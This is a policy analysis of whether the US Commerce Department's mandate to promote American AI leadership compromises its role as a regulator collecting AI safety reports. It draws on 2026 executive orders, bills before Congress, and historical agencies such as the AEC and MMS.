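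In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials who had favored light regulation now wanted to see such models earlier.

CAISI seemed well placed to help. On May 5 it announced agreements giving it access to unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, which, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, were the leading American developers. Within days CAISI deleted the announcement from its website.

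Gold's sources told her that the White House requested the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that officials told CAISI's staff to remove the page without explaining why. Both accounts could be right if only CAISI's leaders heard the reason. The White House apparently objected to the announcement rather than to the agreements, which Gold later described as one of CAISI's strengths.

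The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and, according to Gold, to stay out of meetings with other agencies. The second instruction is more worrying than a missing web page. A testing office can do useful work in secret if its findings reach people who can act on them, but getting the findings to those people is much harder if the office can't attend the meetings where they make decisions.

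### The contest over who should test

Three groups in the administration were fighting over AI policy. Commerce officials wanted a civilian office to keep testing models. National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to do it. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, proposed a large evaluation center under the director of national intelligence. Some pro-industry aides opposed regulation altogether because they feared it would make the United States lose its lead.

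The Next Web reports that Commerce officials thought intelligence agencies would scare companies away from voluntary testing and make other countries suspicious of the results. Some officials preferred the National Security Agency (NSA), which already worked with CAISI. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would hinder the work.

Commerce's argument is strong as long as testing is voluntary, because companies are more likely to cooperate with a department they trust. That trust would matter less if the law required testing, since companies would have to submit their models either way. If reports were mandatory, Commerce's good relations with the industry might even be a reason for concern.

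Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but canceled at the last minute. He worried that it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The Next Web, citing a draft obtained by Axios, says the order would have given CAISI a formal mandate and created reporting requirements for developers of the most powerful models. The technology industry's allies in the administration had lobbied against it because it looked too much like Biden's order.

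In this dispute Commerce favored more testing. The arguments about American leadership that stopped the order came from the president and his aides, who could have made them just as easily if CAISI had belonged to another department.

### The order of June 2026

On June 2 Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409. It asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The earlier draft had reportedly allowed up to 90 days. The order expressly rules out licensing or approval before release, which Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes as more favorable to industry.

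| | Biden's order of 2023 | Trump's order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Agency in charge | Commerce | NSA for testing and early access, Treasury for a framework on disclosing models |
| Models covered | Those above a computing threshold | Those with advanced cyber abilities, as measured by a classified process |
| What developers provide | Plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model itself |
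| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |

Trump's order improves on Biden's by measuring what a model can do, which should work better than computing power, a crude guide to danger. Government testers with access to a model also don't have to trust the company's own results. But these advantages depend on companies taking part. The Congressional Research Service warns that the system could miss important models if major developers decline, if the government defines the covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

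Commerce now has a small share of the work, with NIST, CAISI's parent, helping to develop the disclosure framework but not leading it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Trump moved the lead elsewhere because Commerce promotes the AI industry. Security officials had argued that intelligence agencies should handle a model with Mythos's abilities, and the order concentrates on cyberattacks, which suits the NSA.

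The order did not define a covered model, and officials had until August 1 to do so. It also provided no new money. Gold found that companies were still confused about which models the government would review.

### A ban without a reporting duty

Commerce still had some power over AI developers. In 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable, the version of Mythos meant for the public, over concerns that users could bypass their safeguards. Gold reports that in the same period the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its strongest model to partners that officials had approved. Both companies objected, and Anthropic argued that the government's actions had no technical basis. The disputes were eventually resolved, and both companies released their models widely.

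This is strong evidence that Commerce will sometimes act against a leading American AI company. The White House restricted OpenAI too, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the full explanation. It may have played a part, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to remove safeguards that kept the military from using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

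When Commerce imposed the ban, it could force a company to withdraw a model but had no standing right to see the company's safety tests beforehand. CAISI's agreement with Anthropic may have given it some information, but only what the company was willing to share. Under BIS's proposed rule, Anthropic would have had to answer questions about dangerous abilities and security every quarter if its training run exceeded the threshold. Commerce might still have imposed the ban, but Anthropic's complaint about the facts would have been easier to judge.

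### What remains of Commerce's role

No federal reporting duty had replaced Biden's when Gold's report came out, after the hacking incidents of July 2026. Congress had passed no general AI law, and the review under Trump's June order was voluntary. A House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a political committee that supports AI safety, told Gold he expected major legislation within eight months.

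CAISI might not stay at Commerce either. Gold reports that some people have suggested moving it to another department or into the White House. If it moved to the White House, a commerce secretary who wanted to protect the center's findings from political pressure would have little say over them.

BIS could probably still send AI companies another mandatory survey, since the Congressional Research Service described the main powers of the Defense Production Act as still in effect in August 2026. But the commerce secretary reports to the president, who revoked the last order requiring such a survey.

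## How far the combined mandate explains the failures

Commerce required AI developers to report only once, so its record can't show how a combined mandate affects a regulator that collects reports. Five older cases provide more evidence.

| Case | Where the roles met | What the agency withheld or missed | Remedy | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Its five commissioners | Withheld advisers' doubts about a reactor and the results of cooling tests | Separate agencies, by statute (1974) | Yes |
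| Federal Aviation Administration | Its administrator | Vouched for ValuJet despite critical reports; missed the danger in the 737 MAX's software | Safety ranked first, by statute (1996) | Yes, alongside some promotional duties |
| Minerals Management Service | One division for leasing and safety | Did not act on a warning about blowout preventers | Separate bureaus, by secretary's order (2010) | No, Interior merged them in 2026 |
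| Japan's nuclear safety agency | The trade ministry | Neither disclosed nor acted on tsunami warnings | Independent regulator, by statute (2012) | Mostly, though the ministry has regained one power |
| Export control at Commerce | One under secretary until 1987, then the secretary | Unknown, because licensing deliberations are confidential | Separate under secretary, by statute (1985) | Yes |

The four remedies that legislators wrote into law are still in force, but whether they worked depends on how far the combined mandate caused the failures.

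### Why effort follows credit

If a school starts paying teachers according to their students' test scores, the teachers may work harder at the basic skills on the test but spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test doesn't cover. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) used this example to introduce an economic model of a worker with several tasks.

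In the model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer can't observe effort, only results, which it measures with random error. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each measured result. A bonus for a badly measured result is expensive because it makes the worker's income depend on luck, and the employer has to compensate the worker for that risk. (The compensation is half the worker's risk aversion, times the variance of the error, times the square of the bonus rate.) The employer therefore offers little or no bonus for tasks it can't measure well.

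If all the tasks draw on the same limited attention, a bonus for one takes effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder the other tasks are to measure, the less the employer should reward the one it can measure, and that sometimes it should pay a flat salary. If it can divide the work between two people, it should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, even if the two are equally able.

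Officials rarely earn bonuses, but their agencies get budgets, praise and hostile hearings. Promotion usually gives legislators something to count, such as reactors ordered or leases sold. Successful regulation largely means preventing accidents, and a year without accidents may be due to good inspectors or to luck.

A simpler calculation than theirs shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an agency has 100 staff hours and spends *p* of them on promotion and *r* on regulation. Suppose also that results on each task grow with the square root of the hours, so the first hours achieve the most. The agency maximizes *a*√*p* + *b*√*r*, where *a* and *b* are the credit its overseers give for each kind of result. The best split satisfies *r*/*p* = (*b*/*a*)².

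If overseers give equal credit for promotion and regulation, regulation gets 50 hours. If they give regulation only a fifth as much credit (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.2), it gets about 4. This can happen even if nobody at the agency dislikes safety or favors the industry.

Suppose the legislature moves 50 of the hours to a separate regulator, which can't spend them on promotion. Regulatory results rise from about 2.0 (the square root of 3.85) to 7.1, and promotional results fall from 9.8 to 7.1. If the public values both equally, the total rises from 11.8 to 14.1.

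But each agency now needs its own experts on the industry. If each spends 10 hours duplicating knowledge that one agency could have shared, the total drops to 12.6. That still beats the lopsided combined agency, but not a combined agency whose overseers cared equally about both jobs. With these numbers, a split is worthwhile only if the combined agency would have spent fewer than 10 hours on regulation.

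The gain also depends on the new regulator getting its 50 hours. The overseers who gave regulation too little credit before the split will probably set the new agency's budget, and they could give it 4 hours again. They would at least have to show that choice as a line in the budget, whereas in a combined agency the same decision looks like ordinary management.

Congress's interest in the Minerals Management Service (MMS) shows how the credit for regulation can shrink. In *Structured to Fail?*, the doctoral dissertation behind his later book of that name, Carrigan (2012) examined the congressional hearings where MMS officials testified. Regulation was a main subject of more than 20 hearings in the agency's first 13 years, but an important subject of only one in the next 15. Budget growth also shifted away from regulation. From 1996 to 2009, the leasing and environmental program's budget grew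 by almost $5 million more than the regulatory program's, after losing $29 million relative to it over the previous 14 years.

A separate safety bureau would have faced the same Congress but could not have turned to leasing instead. Carrigan suspects that politicians can steer a combined agency more easily because they can favor one of its missions without threatening the agency's existence. He acknowledges that some theoretical work suggests the opposite, since politicians also find it harder to learn what an agency with several goals is doing.

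### Neglect without capture

Biber applies this kind of reasoning to federal agencies. He predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with a goal that is easier to measure. The agency may still adequately pursue a hard-to-measure goal that conflicts with no other goal, or a safety goal that overseers can easily check.

Biber's explanation of the neglect doesn't require misconduct, special industry influence, or staff who are lazy or pursuing their own aims. Regulatory capture does require the industry to act, so if capture explains an agency's leniency, the leniency should vary with the industry's lobbying, gifts and job offers. On Biber's account, it should vary with what the agency's overseers can count.

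The early Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) fits Biber's account better than it fits capture, because the pressure on it came from Congress rather than the industry. Capture is the better explanation for the MMS inspectors who accepted hunting trips. Japan's nuclear regulators may fit both accounts. The power companies knew more than the regulators did, which may well have made the measurement problem worse, because an agency that can't measure safety itself has to use the industry's figures.

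Agencies sometimes neglect other goals in favor of safety. Biber notes that the Food and Drug Administration must make sure that new drugs are safe and effective, which takes caution, but must also get them to patients promptly. A dangerous drug on the market makes news, while patients who die waiting for a good one are hard to identify. By the same reasoning, an accident may temporarily reverse an agency's priorities by drawing its overseers' attention to safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became much stricter after Three Mile Island, although its mission hadn't changed.

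An agency could in principle solve the problem by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal. Biber doubts that many will, because agencies tend to keep doing what they have always done, and the committed employees they need are usually committed to the main mission. He therefore looks to Congress and the president, who can take decisions back from the agency, split it, or order it to collect better information. They can also have a second agency comment on its decisions or even veto them. Commerce's export licensing already uses such second opinions. All of these remedies are difficult, because legislators have limited time, some goals are too entangled to separate, and vetoes lead to lawsuits.

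Splitting an agency also doesn't make regulation easier to measure. Carrigan and Poole warn that an agency with too many goals may concentrate on whatever is easiest to count, even if that does little for its real purpose. An agency that only regulates can make the same mistake if it counts inspections without checking whether the inspectors found anything.

### The case for keeping the roles together

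The best argument for combining promotion and regulation is that the work can overlap even when the goals conflict. Someone who knows the rock beneath an offshore lease can help set its price and judge whether a drilling plan is safe. In the 2017 book *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan points out that economists have long recommended giving such complementary tasks to the same person or organization, and he argues that combining jobs can be better than dividing them even when their goals conflict.

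The Federal Reserve's defenders made this argument in March 2010, when a House committee asked whether the central bank should keep supervising banks. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, and Paul Volcker, a former chairman, answered that supervision gave the Fed information it needed to set monetary policy and to lend to banks in a crisis, and that the Fed's expertise made it a better supervisor. Critics thought it might go easy on struggling banks to hide its own mistakes. Congress left supervision with the Fed but added a vice chairman to oversee that work. It moved consumer protection to a new bureau, which was formally inside the Fed but had its own director and made its own rules.

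Offshore oil gives less support to the case for separation. Before 1982, the Bureau of Land Management and the Geological Survey split the work and failed to coordinate it. Carrigan credits MMS with tying leasing, the evaluation of oil reserves and safety much more closely together. But the agency's royalty collectors worked in a different state from its offshore staff, and their computer systems were not fully integrated. The offshore regulators failed to pass on revised production reports that the royalty auditors needed. Separating two jobs within an agency can therefore protect one from the other, but it can also lose most of the benefit of having both in one agency.

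When Ken Salazar broke up MMS in 2010, his plan called for "close program coordination" between the new leasing and safety bureaus. Interior reunited the two bureaus in 2026. Years earlier, a review by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, at Carrigan's university, had described a costly cycle in which governments combine agencies to improve coordination, split them to end a conflict, and combine them again when coordination suffers.

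Combining the two roles may also make it clearer who is responsible. The head of a combined agency has to decide how much risk to accept for how much oil, and can't blame another agency for the decision. Carrigan and Poole add that a combined agency avoids turf wars. But its head can also make the decision privately. If promotion and regulation are in separate agencies, a serious dispute has to go to a cabinet secretary, the president or Congress. That is slower, but the decision is then made by officials voters have heard of.

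Carrigan's dissertation also includes a mathematical model of the choice between one combined agency and two separate ones. A combined agency can move staff from one job to the other as conditions change, while separate agencies are stuck with the budgets they were given. This flexibility is most useful when outside events affect the two goals in unrelated ways, because politicians then can't predict where staff will be needed. But uncertainty about the politicians' priorities also does a lot of damage in that situation, since the agency may move staff to the wrong job. Neither arrangement is therefore better in general, though the model suggests that an agency with a clear ranking of its goals has more to gain from combination than one without.

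### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Arguments from individual agencies may never be settled, so Carrigan compared regulators across the whole US government. He used ratings that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave to nearly every federal program between 2002 and 2008. OMB graded each program on purpose, planning, management and results, but Carrigan used only the results score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far a program met its goals. He averaged the scores for each agency, giving more weight to programs with more funding. His data cover 1,062 programs at 144 agencies.

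| Type of agency | Number | Average results score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Doesn't regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has other programs | 38 | 47.9 |

The combined regulators scored 9 points lower than all the other agencies taken together, a gap that would seldom arise by chance (*p* = 0.017). It came to about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for each agency's budget and political leaning, and was the same size when he instead allowed for its budget and department. (A review from the Cato Institute says that combined regulators scored 32 percent lower than pure ones. The averages actually mean that pure regulators scored 32 percent higher, which puts the combined ones 24 percent lower.)

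Having several kinds of work was not enough to explain the gap. Agencies that mixed grants, loans or research with other programs did not score significantly lower than those that didn't, although agencies that mixed direct services with other work did. Staff confusion explains part of the gap. In a government survey, 29 percent of employees at combined regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32 percent elsewhere. The performance gap remained large after Carrigan accounted for this.

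These agencies' regulatory programs scored almost the same as their other programs (49.0 and 48.2). This is a problem for critics of combined mandates, because the regulatory programs should have scored worse if the agencies were sacrificing regulation to their other duties. The combined regulators in Carrigan's study did both jobs rather badly, whereas the agency in the calculation with 100 hours does one very well and the other badly, so the study's results look more like confusion than favoritism.

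The data have serious limits for judging agencies like MMS because Carrigan counted an agency as combined if it had at least one regulatory program and at least one program of any other kind. An agency that inspected factories and also paid for research would count, even if it had no duty to help the factories grow. His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, is more relevant. It finds that when an agency has to both support and restrain the same people or firms, its staff become less certain about its priorities, which helps explain why its work suffers.

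The scores are also a doubtful measure of good regulation. OMB was grading its own administration's programs, and under George W. Bush it gave noticeably higher marks to agencies with a conservative reputation. The Cato Institute's review suggests that a heavy-handed regulator could meet its goals, and so score well, while ruining an industry. Carrigan rightly argues that such biases would matter only if they affected combined regulators in particular, but with only 11 pure regulators, a few odd scores could move their average a good deal. The combined regulators' scores ranged from 2.5 to 86.8, so some of them evidently did very well.

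The ratings also can't show what happens when a government splits an agency, because they compare different agencies over one short period. Nor do they rule out a rare disaster, since a program can meet most of its goals for years before one happens. Carrigan's comparison is good evidence that combined regulators are, on average, worse at reaching their targets, but not that they have more accidents.

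### Cases chosen because they failed

The older cases can't fill this gap, since researchers study the AEC or MMS largely because something went wrong there. Of the 49 regulators in Carrigan's data, 38 had duties besides regulation. If disasters struck regulators at random, more than three-quarters would strike one with other duties, and reformers could blame its mixed mission even if that had made no difference.

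A fair test has to include combined agencies that have had no disaster. One is the FAA's space office. By the end of fiscal 2024, no launch it licensed had killed or seriously injured a member of the public. U.S. airlines also had an unusually good safety record under the FAA's dual mandate before Congress changed its wording in 1996, even though that mandate is the usual example of one that failed.

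Regulators without a promotional mission have also failed. The NRC was not responsible for promoting nuclear power when it overlooked the warning signs before Three Mile Island. In banking, Representative Spencer Bachus cited an examiner's report on the 2008 bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. He said neither the Federal Reserve Bank of New York nor the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped Lehman from using "accounting gimmicks to hide its debt". The critics' complaint about mixed missions can explain at most one of these two failures, because only the Federal Reserve also ran monetary policy.

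Comparisons within a single case are more useful, because the different regulators faced the same danger. Neither the foreign authorities that approved the 737 MAX nor Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had a duty to help the companies concerned, so regulators can make such mistakes without a combined mandate. A combined mandate may still have made accidents more likely, as the investigators of the Gulf oil spill believed, but there is no good evidence in any of the five cases that a separate regulator would have prevented an accident.

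The way officials handled bad news is stronger evidence against combined mandates. A lack of inspectors or engineers can't explain the AEC's secrecy, the public assurances about ValuJet or the Japanese agency's silence about tsunamis, because the government already had the information.

A promotional mission probably also affects disclosure more than it affects accidents. Accidents usually result from a series of mistakes, many of them by companies. But a few officials can withhold a report on their own, and doing so immediately protects the industry's reputation. Any harm comes later, often under a different agency head.

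The evidence therefore best fits the claim that a combined mandate distorts what an agency discloses more reliably than it causes accidents. MMS doesn't fit this claim, since it tried to collect more data on offshore incidents and the president's budget office stopped it. Export licensing is too secret to count as evidence either way. Officials with no industry to promote also hide embarrassing facts. These cases can't show how often pure regulators do so, because investigators usually search an agency's files only after an accident. A better test would start from warnings instead of accidents and compare how quickly both kinds of regulator passed them on, including warnings that weren't followed by an accident.

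## Whether promoting American AI leadership compromises Commerce as a reporting regulator

If a combined mandate mainly distorts what an agency discloses, it should matter a great deal for AI reporting, because a reporting regulator does little except handle information. The charge against Commerce goes like this:

1. The president and Congress judge Commerce partly by whether American companies lead in AI.
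2. An alarming report about an American model threatens that lead.
3. The officials who answer for the lead can influence how Commerce handles the report.
4. Commerce will therefore seek, check or pass on such reports less than it should.

The conclusion also requires officials to use their influence fairly often. Otherwise Commerce has a motive and an opportunity, but not necessarily a habit.

### Motive and opportunity

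Commerce's overseers clearly judge it by American success in AI. Even senators who wanted the department to review AI safety described the work in those terms. Their 2024 bill to create a safety office in Commerce, the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, was called the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act.

But politicians also attack Commerce for promoting too much. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties for stricter controls. A secretary who expects such criticism has a reason to be careful. The criticism came six months after the approvals,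 though, and a secretary can announce a sale the same day.

It is less obvious that an alarming report threatens American leadership. The report is confidential, and its contents may even look like good news. Anthropic's Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws, according to The Next Web. An export official might take that as proof that the American product is the best, even though a security official would see a dangerous model. Commerce could be eager to read such a report and still do nothing about the danger.

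A report becomes a threat to the industry when someone proposes to act on it or when foreign governments hear of it. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked the White House to study foreign AI rules whose thresholds for computing power or model size fall disproportionately on American companies. If Commerce used a computing threshold to decide which American models needed watching, it would presumably find it harder to call a European threshold discriminatory.

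The evidence is strongest that the commerce secretary has the opportunity to let promotion influence regulation. The secretary already oversees export promotion, export control and CAISI, and Congress may add AI reporting. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require AI developers to report to the federal government. According to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the secretary, would write the rules and receive the reports.

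*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that the president appoints and the Senate confirms every under secretary at Commerce except the one in the bill. The post attributes the difference to careless naming, because an earlier draft gave most of the same duties to a CAISI director whom the secretary would appoint. Even so, the bill would give the main recipient of AI reports no source of authority apart from the secretary. CAISI's leaders have not lasted long under a similar arrangement. According to the Associated Press, the center got a new director in April 2026 who lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months.

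It is much harder to establish whether Commerce officials use their influence to protect companies. The most suggestive case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months over suspected chip smuggling. Then Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and in late 2025 Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to listed organizations, until November 23, 2026, after press coverage had made the case notorious.

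A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and sending a case to prosecutors can mean taking it more seriously. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. If the holdings did, that would be a personal conflict of interest rather than a conflict between the department's missions of promoting and regulating the industry.

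There is almost no evidence about how Commerce treats AI reports, because it required them only once and never disclosed how it handled them. Nobody has shown that it neglected alarming reports, so the prediction that it will rests on its incentives and on older cases.

### A report in the week of an export deal

Suppose the quarterly reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 is in force. On Monday an AI company reports in its quarterly answers to BIS that its testers found its newest model could break into the controls of a simulated power grid without human help. On Friday the secretary of commerce is due to attend a ceremony where a foreign government will sign a contract for American chips, data centers and the company's AI models.

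| Step | Who at Commerce could act | What a promotional motive might change | Could an outsider notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who reports | BIS, when it wrote the rule | It sets a threshold that few exporters reach | Yes, because BIS publishes the threshold |
| Deciding what they report | BIS staff who write the questions | They don't ask a follow-up question about real power grids | Hardly, because the questions go only to the company |
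| Collecting | BIS staff who manage deadlines | They give the company an extra week to clarify its answers | No, because extensions look routine |
| Verifying | BIS, with CAISI's help | BIS accepts the company's word that a new safeguard works | No, unless the company has told another agency |
| Analysing and escalating | The head of BIS and the secretary | They call the security agencies next Monday instead of today | No, unless someone leaks the report |
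| Sharing or publishing | The secretary | He doesn't tell the energy department or the buyer | No, because the law keeps the reports secret |
| Penalising | BIS | It overlooks an incomplete answer | Only in part, because outsiders can't see the penalties BIS decides against |

Nobody has to lie at any of these steps. The official who waits a week can say that the result is preliminary, that the foreign buyer will get a version with safeguards, and that a false alarm would embarrass the country, and all of this may be true. A cautious agency with no exports to promote might also wait a week to repeat the test. The delay would look suspicious only if the official made no effort to repeat the test until the buyer had signed.

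Commerce officials would find it harder to delay acting on a chip export application than on an AI report, because other departments can review the application. BIS's proposed rule for AI reports included no such review, so officials at Defense and Energy might not know that a report exists and therefore couldn't ask what happened to it.

The people most likely to notice are the BIS analyst who read the report and the company's own testers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An inspector general, who investigates a department from within, could also examine the files, but inspectors general have become weaker. Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, find that the government is getting less oversight,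 amid canceled reports, deleted pages and mass firings.

The FRONTIER Act would make a delay easier to detect. According to Trahan's summary, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports, and the largest developers would have to hire a private verification organization. If that organization decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. Someone outside Commerce would then know when the secretary was warned.

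But the secretary could still wait until the contract was signed, and no other federal official could step in, because the bill would make the secretary's emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which the federal government may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Even if the NSA were certain that the model was dangerous, it would have to persuade the secretary, who was flying to the ceremony.

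### What can be said for Commerce

Commerce's defenders can point out that a report by itself doesn't stop a sale, so the department has only a weak motive to neglect routine reports. The motive would be stronger under the FRONTIER Act, because a report could lead to restrictions on the industry the department promotes. The secretary could suspend or restrict a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed. Violations could cost a company $10 million a day.

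Commerce's promotional role is also relevant to the bill's standard, which treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Private verifiers would apply this test, but the under secretary would license and oversee them. A department that spends much of its time describing the benefits of American AI is probably more likely to overestimate those benefits than to underestimate them.

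Companies may also tell more to an agency they trust. Gold reports that much of the industry thinks CAISI should be the government's natural point of contact for AI companies, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Trust would help somewhat even if reporting were compulsory, because a company could still choose to answer questions narrowly or to mention problems nobody asked about. But a company may prefer Commerce because the department understands the technology or because it is lenient. Comparing what the same developer tells Commerce and the NSA would help show how much each reason matters, but both agencies have reasons to keep that information secret.

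A third defense is that America can't lead in AI unless its products are safe. The Federation of American Scientists argues that buyers need AI they can rely on, and that the United States can't credibly lead the writing of international standards without trusted ways to evaluate models. The Federation's examples are medical assistants that recommend harmful treatment and AI agents that misspend money. Faults like these hurt the customer, so an agency that promotes exports has good reason to look for them.

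If an AI model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the people harmed will not be its customers, for whom it may work perfectly. Safety therefore affects sales least for some of the dangers that mandatory reports are meant to reveal. A catastrophe would also hurt sales, but the Atomic Energy Commission withheld test results even though it knew that an accident could ruin the nuclear industry.

BIS has its own security mission, with investigators, penalties and experience handling secrets. Commerce has used export controls against both Nvidia and Anthropic, so it is capable of hurting a leading American company. Its chip approvals are less reassuring because they included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. By May no buyer had received any of these chips, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

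BIS's security work also mostly aims to keep American technology from foreigners who should not have it. That experience would help it recognize the importance of a stolen model or a suspicious overseas customer. It would help less if a model escaped its developer's control in California, since that may involve no foreigner and no export.

Finally, CAISI's technical staff would be hard to replace. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that senior AI researchers earn at least five times the pay cap for most government workers, and that recent government-funded research centers took about 18 months to establish. But Commerce is already losing such people, including Paul Christiano, CAISI's senior technical adviser, who had left by the time the LessWrong post appeared. The post also notes that the FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, and would create a new office without authorizing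 funding for it or giving it special power to hire experts.

CAISI's skills are a good reason to keep its team together, but they don't settle who should receive the reports. The team could test models for a regulator in another department, much as it already works with the NSA.

### What lawmakers and critics have proposed

Most of the leading proposals in Congress give Commerce some part in overseeing AI, but they disagree about how much to trust it with.

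Obernolte and Trahan would give it nearly everything. Obernolte's separate bill to write CAISI into law would also keep the center within Commerce. The text before the House Science Committee (2026) lets the secretary study moving CAISI, but only to another Commerce agency or into its own agency within the department. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wants NIST, CAISI's parent, to write safety standards for models that could cause catastrophes, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

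Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill in November 2026 that would divide the work between Commerce and the NSA. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Commerce would write the regulations in coordination with security agencies. Developers would give the NSA their models and test results before release, and would generally have to follow its recommendations. An official at Commerce could still weaken the rules, but could not prevent the NSA from seeing an alarming result.

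Another bill, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give Commerce only an advisory role. Companies would report serious incidents within 15 days to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By November, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act too, and Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes.

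The debate over Commerce's fitness has focused more on its capacity than on its promotional mission. The LessWrong post predicts that the FRONTIER Act would create an "unprepared, underpowered office". Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former congressman, objects that the FRONTIER Act lets developers decide whether to release risky models. He credits the bill for letting the government halt a release, which would be Commerce's job.

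Some of Commerce's supporters acknowledge the conflict. The Special Competitive Studies Project describes the department as "traditionally focused on promoting business and trade" and mentions worries about industry influence, but it still wants Commerce to lead on AI. It proposes that Commerce's standards institute join AI companies in building test environments to speed up the development of AI agents. The institute's staff might help a company build an agent and later have to report that it was dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists comes closer to addressing this problem, since it wants Commerce's proposed AI laboratory to be independent of commercial interests.

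### Commerce or the White House

The pressure to protect AI companies may instead come from the president. The White House had CAISI delete an announcement in May 2026, and Donald Trump himself announced the sale of H200 chips to China. In November he and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive, and the board did so.

If this explanation is right, giving the reports to another executive agency would achieve much less. Security agencies face pressure too. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee 2026) argues that firings and canceled security clearances are teaching intelligence staff to keep quiet to protect their jobs. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is now also Trump's AI czar, with the task of keeping America ahead in AI.

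Secrecy would make any such pressure harder to see. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. He wants officials to explain these decisions in public.

One way to tell the explanations apart is to ask who ordered a change. The order to delete CAISI's announcement appears to have come from the White House. This test will miss some cases, however, because a secretary who knows what the president wants can act without an order.

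Commerce has had a duty to develop American trade since 1903, so that duty can't explain why the department surveyed AI developers under Joe Biden but apparently has not done so under Donald Trump. Commerce's promotional work on AI did grow in 2025, but it was Trump who expanded it. This is modest evidence that the White House, rather than the department's promotional duty, accounts for the difference, since there are only two administrations to compare.

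Comparing different agencies under the same president would be more informative. Suppose Commerce's CAISI and the NSA both test a model and find the same danger. If the NSA warns other departments at once and Commerce waits, Commerce's mission is a likely cause, although a difference in expertise could also explain the delay. If both wait, the White House is the more likely cause. Trump's order of June 2026 could produce such cases, since it put the NSA in charge of testing while CAISI kept its own agreements with developers. Outsiders would need Congress to find out when each agency found the danger and when it warned others.

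A small export deal would be a better test of Commerce's own conflict of interest than a famous one. The president may care about a sale worth billions of dollars, but probably not about a modest contract that an office at Commerce has spent a year arranging. If Commerce handled alarming reports more slowly before small deals like that, White House pressure would be an unlikely explanation.

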